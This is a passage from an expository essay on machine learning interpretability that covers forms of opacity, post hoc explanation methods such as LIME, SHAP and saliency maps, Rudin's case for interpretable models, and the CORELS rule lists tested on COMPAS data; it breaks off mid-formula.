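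Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency, and a system can have any of them without the others.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. A program can lack it even if it uses no machine learning. Climate modellers join separate models of clouds, oceans and ice, and get them to work together by adding patches that have no theoretical motivation. After enough patches, nobody can say exactly which algorithm the whole program carries out.

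Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey programmed the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that the field had not noticed. Until then, they had known which calculation they wanted but not that the code was doing something slightly different.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code would not reveal this. Creel also treats biased data as a problem of run transparency. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same offences, a score that uses past arrests will reproduce the bias, and a defendant cannot discover this from the formula alone.

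An engineer can look up every weight in a neural network and, at least in a smaller network, trace how each unit responds to a new image. But she still cannot say why the network classifies images correctly or how much each unit contributed. According to Creel, she knows how the code carries out the learned algorithm, in the sense that she can trace it, but lacks functional transparency.

Creel's functional transparency is similar to Räz's functional interpretability, but not identical. Two programs may sort a list of names by different methods and always return the same list. Someone who knows only that the output is in alphabetical order has grasped the whole function, and so has functional interpretability, but lacks functional transparency because they don't know which algorithm either program uses. Grasping the function may be enough for a regulator who wants to know which photographs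 lead to which outputs.

### What the network has learned, and who wants to know

The philosopher Florian Boge divides the opacity of networks differently, into how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns the way training automatically changes a network's function in response to data, according to a definition quoted in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026). Greif explains what-opacity as a lack of insight into what the model represents. Reducing one kind of opacity does not necessarily reduce the other.

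In the pneumonia project, for example, the researchers knew how they had trained their neural network but learned about the asthma pattern from a different model's rules. Even the asthma weight in the logistic regression did not show that asthma was standing in for intensive care. People can know which pattern a model uses and still lack evidence about what connects it to the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

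Carlos Zednik starts from the people who want explanations and sorts their questions into what, how, why and where. He borrows three levels of analysis from David Marr, who studied vision. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows, and the implementational level covers the parts that carry out that procedure. According to Beisbart and Räz, Zednik expects a model's creator to ask how the model turns inputs into outputs, which calls for an answer at the algorithmic or implementational level. A person subject to the model's decision is more likely to ask why, which calls for an answer at the computational level. A list of activated units might therefore help the developer of the melanoma network but not the patient.

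Building frameworks like this is one of four tasks that Beisbart and Räz set for philosophers in this field. Another is to clarify what interpretability means. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, for example, argue that people can already explain networks, because networks are causal systems and people can give causal accounts of their output. They reserve "interpretation" for using a second explanation to make such an account easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction stipulative. They argue that computer scientists would be unlikely to put so much work into explainability if they already had the explanations, and that these scientists want to understand the model rather than an explanation of it.

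A third task is to say why interpretability is valuable, since Krishnan, for instance, thinks people should pursue its supposed benefits directly. The last is to work out what people can reasonably expect of it. Beisbart and Räz describe a dilemma in which a complete explanation of a large network would be too complicated to understand, while a simplified one would be partly false. They suggest that explanations should have to be true but that understanding can rest on simplified models, as it often does in science, as long as users know where the models go wrong. We would then have some understanding of networks now and perhaps explanations later, but this proposal depends on the contested view that people can understand something through falsehoods.

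### Opacity in training

Researchers may record every weight throughout a network's training, along with the code, data and settings, and still not understand why the training went as it did. In "grokking", for example, a network fits its training data early on but begins to predict new data well only much later. Stein and Raidl call this lack of understanding "learning opacity". They explain it by treating training as a complex dynamical system, like an ecosystem or the weather. The weights are the system's state, the learning algorithm is the law by which that state changes, and the training data are the system's environment.

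They identify three properties of complex systems that training shares. One is feedback. In gradient descent, the usual training method, each weight changes by

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε · (slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ)

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the steps. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and for the inputs 1 and 2 the right answer is 10. If both weights start at 0, the error is 10 and the slopes of the squared error are −20 and −40. With ε = 0.1, the weights become 2 and 4, and the prediction is 2 + 8 = 10. But if w₂ starts at 3, the error is only 4 and w₁ rises by 0.8 instead of 2. How far each weight moves depends on all the others, and its move then affects theirs.

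Feedback often prevents scientists from finding a formula for how a natural system develops, so they simulate it. Machine-learning researchers do not need a simulation, because they can run the real process. But without a useful theory of how the weights develop, they have to experiment and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl cite complaints that researchers often design such experiments to favour their own methods, and that some findings have failed to replicate.

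This difficulty arises when feedback is combined with the nonlinear operations of a network. Feedback alone cannot produce it. The model in the example is linear, so with enough data its error surface is a bowl, and training reaches the bottom from any starting point if the training steps are small enough.

Stein and Raidl's next property is sensitivity to initial conditions. They illustrate it with the earlier rule 4x(1 − x). After ten repetitions, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.53, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996. For networks, their evidence concerns the distribution from which researchers draw the starting weights. In one experiment, changing a single parameter of this distribution determined whether training converged. In another, a similar change made a difference of up to 12 percentage points in test error. This sensitivity is looser than in the 4x(1 − x) example because it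 depends on the choice of distribution rather than the exact starting values. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that what counts as a small change is debatable.

Training is also sensitive to the data. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which an imperceptible change to one training image reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The order of the data matters too. How well a network learned to classify shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it saw squares and circles before more varied rectangles and ellipses.

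In all these cases researchers have complete access, but they cannot predict even roughly what will happen without running the training. This applies de Regt and Dieks's criterion to the learning process instead of the finished function. Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of machine learning rather than from limited access or cognitive limitations. They suspect that some of it is irreducible, and that trying to reduce opacity by any means other than building interpretable models from the start might be "a pipe dream".

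That conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. What researchers can anticipate depends on what they know, and they can now anticipate more. The researchers who ran both experiments on starting weights also derived rules for choosing the distribution, and these rules are now standard. Stein and Raidl themselves see some hope in coarser descriptions. Ecologists, for example, can describe how predator and prey numbers rise and fall without following any single hunt.

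Opaque training does not always produce an opaque function either. Breiman found that growing a decision tree is also sensitive to the data, but a small tree is easy to read whatever form it takes.

### A price formula and a network compared

The table applies these distinctions to the first flat-price formula, 50 + 3 · area − 1 · age, and to a melanoma network with about five million weights. All rows except those on secrecy and illiteracy assume a skilled reader who has the code, the parameters and the training data.

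| Distinction | Price formula | Melanoma network |
|---|---|---|
| Following every step | Takes seconds | Takes months by hand |
| Secrecy | Opaque if the estate agent hides it | Opaque if the owner hides it |
| Technical illiteracy | Opaque to people who cannot read a formula | Opaque to most people |
| Mismatch of scale | None | Severe, even for experts |
| Functional transparency | Yes | No |
| Structural transparency | Yes | Largely, since the code is short and traceable |
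| Run transparency | Requires a record of the data and the run | Requires the same |
| How-opacity | Low, since training solves three equations | High |
| What-opacity | Low, since each weight has a plain meaning | High |
| A developer's how-question | Multiply and add | A traceable answer, but too long to use |
| An affected person's why-question | The flat's area and age | No short answer |
| Learning opacity | Very low | High, even with complete records |

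Publishing the estate agent's price formula does not make it transparent to everyone. A buyer who never learned algebra may not understand it, although a sentence about euros per square metre would help. Logistic regression is harder for a layperson because its weights are in log odds. A pneumonia patient who learns that a finding adds 0.35 to her log odds of dying may not know whether to be alarmed.

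The network, however, is opaque only in some ways. A programmer can write the code that computes its output in about ten lines and explain each line to a colleague. Both may understand the code completely without knowing which photographs will get a high probability of melanoma, because that depends on the weights.

Some of these differences are a matter of degree. The price formula takes two multiplications and the network about five million. The hospital readmission model, with its 4,456 terms, falls in between, and at one term a second a patient's score would take about an hour and a quarter to work out. But the meaning of its parts makes it much closer to the price formula, because each term is a graph or heat map that a doctor can read, which is not true of a typical weight in the network.

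## Explaining a black box after training, from 2016

A patient who wants to know why the melanoma network gave her mole a high probability needs a post hoc explanation. To produce one, someone has to run the trained network on altered photographs, or calculate how its output responds to small changes in the image, and report the result in a form she can understand.

The main methods for doing this answer different questions, which is easiest to see with a very small black box. Suppose it takes the number of shares someone holds, x₁, and the change in the share price in euros, x₂, and returns the profit:

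f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

With two shares, the profit is 6 euros if the price rises by 3 euros and −6 euros if it falls by 3. The user does not know the formula and can only try inputs and look at outputs.

### Fitting a line around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME makes up inputs around the one in question, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple model to the outputs. It picks the simple model g that minimises

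Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the made-up inputs z. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original input, so g has to be most accurate near that input. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models and capped the number of inputs that g could include.

For two shares and a rise of 3 euros, take four made-up inputs at equal distances, with holdings of 1 or 3 shares and rises of 2 or 4 euros. The profits are 2, 4, 6 and 12. The best linear fit is

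g = 6 + 3 · (x₁ − 2) + 2 · (x₂ − 3)

and it misses each of the four profits by 1. Its coefficients, 3 and 2, are the slopes of f at (2, 3). One more share would have earned another 3 euros, and one more euro on the price would have earned another 2. If the made-up inputs are twice as far away, the coefficients are still 3 and 2, but each miss grows to 4. A user who sees only the coefficients cannot tell how good the fit is.

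For texts and images, LIME deletes words or greys out patches instead of changing numbers slightly. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset, which its accuracy score did not reveal.

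Ribeiro and colleagues also described cases where LIME fails. A list of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro". And if f bends sharply even close to the input, no line fits it well there.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to a model's inputs and called the method SHAP. It needs a baseline that represents not knowing the inputs. SHAP switches the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

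Let the baseline be no shares and no price change. If the shares come first, the profit stays at 0 when the holding goes from 0 to 2, because the price has not moved. It then rises by 6 when the price change goes from 0 to 3. If the price comes first, the shares get the 6 and the price gets nothing. Each input averages (0 + 6)/2 = 3. In general, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

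where M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of the other inputs, and f(S) is the output with the inputs in S at their actual values and the rest at baseline. With two inputs, both weights are one half.

The values depend on the baseline. With a baseline of one share and a rise of 1 euro, they are 2 for the shares and 3 for the price, so the price looks more important. The slopes made the shares look more important, and the zero baseline gives a tie. All three results are correct for the same function and input.

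Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only numbers assigned to the inputs that meet three conditions. The numbers plus the baseline output must equal the model's output. A missing input must get zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. LIME's coefficients can violate the first condition. If LIME switches the shares and the price on and off, using zero for "off" and weighting all combinations equally, it also gives each a coefficient of 3, but its constant is −1.5, so it predicts a profit of 4.5 instead of 6.

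In practice, SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the unknown inputs might take, rather than using a single baseline. It usually assumes that the inputs are independent. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, so the software estimates the SHAP values from a sample of subsets.

### Slopes as pictures

A saliency map shows which pixels matter to an image classifier's output. The simplest version calculates the slope of the score for a class, such as "melanoma", with respect to each pixel, and displays the slopes as an image. For the share function, this image would have two pixels, with values 3 and 2.

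Raw slopes make noisy pictures, so researchers devised variants. One multiplies each slope by the input's value, which gives 6 for the shares and 6 for the price in this example, twice the profit in total. Integrated gradients averages each input's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the change in that input. From (0, 0), the slope for the shares grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the shares get 2 · 1.5 = 3, and the price also gets 3. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and sets negative slopes to zero at each unit. GradCAM uses slopes at a late layer instead of at the pixels and produces a coarse heat map.

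### The nearest different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, started from what people affected by a decision could do with an explanation. A rejected applicant may learn that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. To find such a statement, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an input x′ that makes

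λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

small, where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the actual input x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce bias against black students. They asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the answers included an earlier grade average of −1.6. They then added up the absolute changes instead, dividing each by how much that variable typically varies, and allowed race only its two recorded values. This gave explanations people could use, such as that one student would have needed an exam score of 34.0, and another a score of 33.5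 and to be white.

The second answer is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but the first is not evidence that race had no effect, because a counterfactual describes only one way to reach the other outcome.

The table shows each method's result for the share function. The counterfactual is the smallest total change in the inputs that raises the profit by 3 euros.

| Method | Two shares, price up 3 | Two shares, price down 3 | Question it answers |
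|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 3 and 2 | −3 and 2 | How fast would the profit change if one input changed slightly? |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3 and 3 | −3 and −3 | How much of the difference from the baseline does each input get? |
| Counterfactual | Hold 3 shares | Hold 1 share | What is the nearest way to do better by 3? |

Someone who concluded from the first column that shares increase profit would lose money when the price fell. The methods are not wrong, because the effect of a share does depend on the price, but one number for each input cannot represent this interaction. If f were a sum of one part for the shares and one for the price, f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) would have to equal f(0, 1) + f(1, 0), because both totals would contain the same four parts. But the first total is 1 and the second is 0. A user could collect slopes at many points and notice that the slope for the shares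 always equals the price change. This is feasible with two inputs, but a photograph has thousands.

### Testing saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that bright pixels on the object make a saliency map look convincing but are poor evidence that it is faithful to the network. They replaced the learned weights of a network that recognised objects in photographs with random ones, starting at the output and working back in 17 stages. At each stage they made new maps of the same photographs. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are gone.

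In another experiment they shuffled the labels of small images, such as handwritten digits, so that the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. They trained networks to memorise more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, then compared the maps for these networks with the maps for networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed in both experiments. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible long after the positive and negative values had been scrambled, partly because this method multiplies by the input. If the background of a digit is zero, the product there is zero whatever the network has learned, so the digit stands out. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some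 of the saliency maps.

Later work qualified the earlier conclusions about particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the slopes unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When it used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the checks, as plain slopes did. It also pointed out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

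Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image classifier called HiT. The maps changed considerably when the weights were randomised, and the paper concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This goes further than the evidence, which comes from the model's designers and shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Slopes for the share function would pass a similar test, since replacing multiplication with addition would change the slopes at (2, 3) from 3 and 2 to 1 and 1. But the original slopes would still not reveal that the function multiplies. Passing the test is therefore only a weak reason to believe a map, although failing it is a good reason to reject one for most purposes.

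### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin objects to post hoc explanation in general. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be an understandable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the black box. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is wrong for some inputs, and users cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten. For high-stakes decisions, she would use an interpretable model from the start.

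Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model gets them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS reoffending scores and included race among the inputs. It then claimed that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Because of that correlation, a rule based on race could predict the scores fairly well without matching how COMPAS calculates them.

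The dilemma is strongest against a simple model that is supposed to stand in for the black box everywhere. Someone who worked out that the share function multiplies could throw the black box away. But it is exactly true that one more share would have earned another 3 euros, and knowing this does not let anyone replace f. Most counterfactuals are likewise incomplete rather than false, and they mislead only if a user applies them where they do not hold. Rudin has a separate complaint about incomplete explanations. She shows nearly identical saliency maps for why an image might contain a Siberian husky and why it might contain a flute. Someone who knows which parts of an image a network uses may have no idea how it uses them.

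The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), defends explanations even when they are strictly false. Scientists often understand things through idealisations. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is not true of any real gas, but the law helps people understand how pressure depends on volume and temperature. A linear approximation of a network might similarly make a pattern easier to see by leaving out detail.

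This is a good answer to the claim that any inaccuracy is disqualifying. But chemists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures, whereas LIME's coefficients for the share function were 3 and 2 whether the line was off by 1 or by 4, so a user can't tell from them how large the error is. An idealisation also has to be accurate about whatever the user is asking. If a model is wrong about the effect of race, it doesn't help a defendant who wants to know whether her race affected her score.

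In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that explanations may rightly favour intelligibility over completeness. People justify decisions by citing beliefs and aims. For example, a judge might say she was lenient because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli borrows from Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli thinks that in many cases people can judge whether an automated decision was justified if the explanation cites something like beliefs and aims and lets them track the system's behaviour. He accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation.

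An explanation that tracks a model's behaviour is still faithful in a way, though, to the predictor function if not to the inner computation. A rule that predicts COMPAS scores from race may match the scores of the people in the data. But if Rudin is right about COMPAS, the rule gives the wrong answer when someone asks what score a defendant would get if only her race were different. Anyone appealing against a decision needs that sort of answer. If Zerilli's condition covers such what-if questions, it rules out Rudin's worst case, and their remaining disagreement is largely an empirical one about how often post hoc methods meet the condition.

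### Watson's challenges

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, thinks that researchers who demand faithful explanations often fail to say what the explanations should be faithful to. He imagines a patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. Jack may want to know why the model produced this diagnosis, perhaps because he suspects it used his race. Or he may want to know what in his body accounts for the disease.

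Breiman's method scrambles an input's values to see how much the model relies on that input. If the inputs include sex and pregnancy, scrambling either one creates records of pregnant men. Critics object that the model was not trained on such patients, so its errors on them are weak evidence of whether pregnancy matters. They prefer methods that account for how inputs vary together. Watson argues that both sides are right because the methods serve different purposes. Scrambling suits an auditor who wants to know what the model does with its inputs, while the other methods suit a scientist studying the disease, who will also need evidence from outside the model.

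Watson also complains that popular methods don't report error rates. In science, a claim becomes credible by passing tests it would probably have failed if it were false, but the usual software for LIME and SHAP reports a coefficient without estimating its error. He reproduces an example from Wachter and colleagues in which a linear approximation gives the same input a positive, negative or zero weight, depending on how large an area around that input it covers. Random sampling adds more uncertainty, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified it as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. To show that deception is also possible, Watson cites researchers who built a racist classifier that passed fairness audits by both LIME and SHAP.

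Some methods partly meet this demand. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced "anchors", if-then rules that hold with a chosen minimum probability near the input. For Jack, an anchor might be the rule that almost any patient with his heart rate and two of his blood values would get the same diagnosis.

Finally, Watson criticizes researchers for treating an explanation as a product that software computes once. He thinks of it as a process in which people ask a question, get an answer and ask again. Jack's doctor might learn that heart rate mattered most to the result, and then ask whether a slightly lower rate would have changed it.

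### Causes or mathematics

Watson regards all these methods as causal, because they identify changes to the inputs that would change the output. In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that networks are already explainable under ordinary theories of scientific explanation, some of which are causal. On one of these theories, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. Adding premises makes the deduction harder to follow but no less valid, so complexity does not make a network less explainable.

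An interpretation, in their terms, makes an explanation easier to understand. It can be total or partial, global or local, and approximate or exact. LIME's interpretations are local and approximate. Separating interpretation from explanation clarifies LIME's purpose, but Rudin's problem remains, because an approximate interpretation can still be wrong where it matters.

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, rejects the causal reading. Electrical events in a chip cause other electrical events, but people who ask why a model gave an output are usually asking about a function, which would be the same on any other working computer. Functions are abstract and have no causes or effects. Buijsman proposes that explanations of models describe dependence without causation. If the input had been different, the output would have been different, just as the product of 2 and 3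 would not be 6 if the 3 were a 4.

This raises a problem about direction, because people explain an output by its input and never the reverse, while dependence in mathematics can run both ways. Counterfactual methods even start with a desired output and calculate an input that would produce it. Buijsman's solution is that the program's fixed order of execution gives the explanation its direction, since any computer running the model must have the input before it can produce the output.

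Buijsman's reading changes little in practice for the methods in this section because, as he notes, running the program gives the same answers as the abstract function unless there are bugs or hardware faults. It matters more for explanations that do not concern a particular run. For example, a theorem shows that, outside special cases, no risk score can meet several common definitions of fairness at once if the groups have different underlying rates. The theorem explains why developers keep running into this trade-off by identifying a mathematical constraint rather than a cause.

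### A credit score in court

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice took a different view on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. She asked the agency how it had reached that rating.

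The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, partly because people need to understand an automated decision to contest it. A company therefore cannot meet the requirement just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

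That suggestion resembles the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, and the priority on intelligibility is close to Zerilli's. But the court also required an account of what the company actually did, so a plausible explanation that does not match the scoring model should not qualify. Using a simple model is not enough either, because a printed logistic regression would not help a customer contest her score if she has never heard of log odds.

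A company cannot avoid the duty to explain simply by calling its model a trade secret. If it claims that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see.

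## The proposal to replace black boxes with interpretable models, from 2018

Rudin's 2018 paper is best known for its attack on post hoc explanation, but much of it is a case for building interpretable models instead. Rudin argues that hospitals and courts rarely have to choose between a good prediction and one they can follow. They would face that choice if black boxes were the only accurate models, and many would then reasonably prefer the good prediction.

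Rudin gives no general definition of an interpretable model, because the restrictions that help people understand a model differ from field to field. A model may be restricted to a few terms, to an additive form, or to an output that never falls when a certain input rises. For tables of data she usually asks for few terms, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. She describes a spectrum from models that people understand completely to models with only light restrictions, and she sees a "chasm" between all of these and black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

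### When a simple model is accurate enough

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, which in practice means tables with columns such as age or number of earlier arrests. When such data is well prepared, she writes, neural networks, random forests and boosted trees (sums of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones) often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for photographs and sound recordings, where a single pixel or audio sample means nothing by itself.

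Rudin thinks there is little evidence for a general conflict between accuracy and interpretability. In 2016 the American military research agency DARPA illustrated its call for work on explainable AI with a graph in which more explainable methods were less accurate. The graph used no data and had no units on its axes. Rudin also complains that journals tend to reject papers that report no gain in accuracy, so researchers tune their own methods carefully and the older ones carelessly. Efron had said much the same to Breiman in 2001.

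Rudin's best example is a competition that the credit-scoring company FICO held in 2018. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable additive model instead. She reports that the interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes, and her team's entry won a prize.

Her other argument is that people can correct a model they understand. She had worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using free-text repair tickets, manhole inspection reports, and records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The large gains came when the team read the models, found mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and tried again. The most accurate models they found had few terms. This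 experience supports using readable models during development more clearly than it supports deploying them, because a black box can also be trained on the corrected data.

People who use a deployed model need to combine its predictions with what they know from elsewhere. COMPAS, the reoffending score, doesn't take into account how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for this themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to. If they could see the formula, they would notice that it leaves out the seriousness of the charge.

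### The best short list of rules

Rudin's most striking example of a simple model comes from an algorithm called CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used it to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would face a new charge within two years. Rudin was one of the team. One of the resulting models predicts a new charge for

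- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no new charge for everyone else. It has no other rules, so a reader can object to it without running it. For instance, a reader could object that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences gets the same prediction as a 40-year-old man with ten.

CORELS looks for the rule list d that minimises

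R(d) = (share of training cases that d gets wrong) + λK

where K is the number of rules, not counting the final "everyone else". The number λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule costs as much as getting another 1 per cent of the cases wrong, so it has to reduce the error by at least 1 percentage point to be worth including. A list of three rules that gets 33 per cent of cases wrong scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A list of eight rules would have to bring the error down to 28 per cent to match it.

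The CART method for growing trees also penalises size, but it picks one question at a time and never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Rudin says such methods may use 200 conditions where five would be enough. When such a method gives poor results, nobody can tell whether the search failed or no small tree fits the data.

CORELS avoids this by ruling out every alternative. For Broward County it had about 122 possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male", which can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion of five. It doesn't have to check them all, because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction and later rules cannot undo its mistakes. Suppose λ is 0.005 and the best list so far scores 0.345. If the first two rules of another list get 34 per cent of all cases wrong, any list that begins with them scores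 at least 0.34 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.35. CORELS can discard all those lists at once, including nearly 1.7 million with five rules.

It generally finds the best list within seconds and proves it is the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only lists made from the given conditions and scored on the training data, so it does not rule out a better decision tree, additive model or network.

Rudin describes a similar method for scoring systems, in which a doctor or parole officer adds up a few whole-number points. People have designed these systems by hand since at least 1928. The shortcut of fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights can badly damage the model. If two findings each have a weight of 0.45, both round to zero, even though together they should add nearly one point to a patient's score. The RiskSLIM algorithm therefore searches directly for whole-number weights from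 −10 to 10, and penalizes each weight that isn't zero.

### COMPAS in Broward County

The data came from ProPublica, which had collected records of people in the county who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. After dropping incomplete records, Angelino and colleagues had 6,907 people, 46 per cent of whom faced a new charge within two years. They divided the records into ten parts and, for each part, tested a rule list learned from the other nine. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

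| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists (λ = 0.005) | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 1.9 points |
| Predicting "no new charge" for everyone | about 54% | |

The tested lists are close variants of the one above, mostly with slightly different age ranges. They correctly predict the outcome for three or four more people than COMPAS does in a test group of about 690, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups. As far as these figures show, the lists and COMPAS are equally accurate, and both are wrong about one person in three.

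The comparison with COMPAS is less useful as evidence about complexity. Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model and that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if the company published it, so the rule lists matched a model that was secret rather than complicated. The random forest is a better comparison, and Angelino and colleagues report that the rule lists matched the accuracy of such methods too.

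The rules were readable but still unfair, because like COMPAS they wrongly predicted a new charge much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues let the algorithm use race in some runs, and none of the best lists included it. They suggest that the difference arose because black defendants in these data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 against 2.6. Someone who thinks that the number of recorded crimes partly reflects where police patrol can object to the rule that uses it, but a defendant with a COMPAS score of 8 has no such rule to object to.

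Rudin also argues that complicated models invite clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, many of which people type in from a questionnaire. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and mistakes are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

so about 73 per cent of forms have a mistake. Rudin says only that more than half would. A rule list that needs age, sex and number of prior offences would have a mistake on about 3 per cent of forms. If one careless clerk makes most of the mistakes, they will be concentrated in fewer forms and the 73 per cent will be too high. And many mistakes in a long questionnaire will hardly change the score, while recording four prior offences instead of three can reverse the prediction of the rule list. The argument is still a good one, because nobody outside the company can check which of the 130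 answers matter. Short forms are not immune either. Angelino and colleagues mention a published score with only nine factors that officials had miscalculated in serious criminal cases.

### A duty to look for a simpler model

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Before selling a black box, a company would have to show that no such model existed, and selling one when such a model did exist could count as false advertising. Since a company can hardly charge for each use of a model that consists of three published rules, she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She also offers a weaker version, in which companies could still sell black boxes but would have to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

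The stronger version depends on what "equally well" means. If half a percentage point counts as a difference, a vendor can nearly always find a test on which the black box wins. It also depends on how hard someone has looked for an interpretable model. Rudin admits that these models take more computing and expertise to build. Many organisations have no one who can do it, and a vendor's brief, failed attempt is weak evidence that no interpretable model would perform equally well. The weaker version handles this better because competitors and academics can try to beat a published figure. Rudin acknowledges that if governments applied her rule too broadly, companies might stop working on problems where machine learning could help.

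Cynthia Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes decision that required a fully black-box model, despite having worked in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. These fields mostly use structured data, so her experience is weaker evidence about medical images.

### Why a simple model might exist

Even if simple models have done well in many cases, a modeller with a new dataset must still decide whether to search for one. Rudin bases her answer on the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. She argues that if the data permit a large and varied set of accurate models, the set probably includes a simple one.

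Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into mathematics. For a class of models F and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

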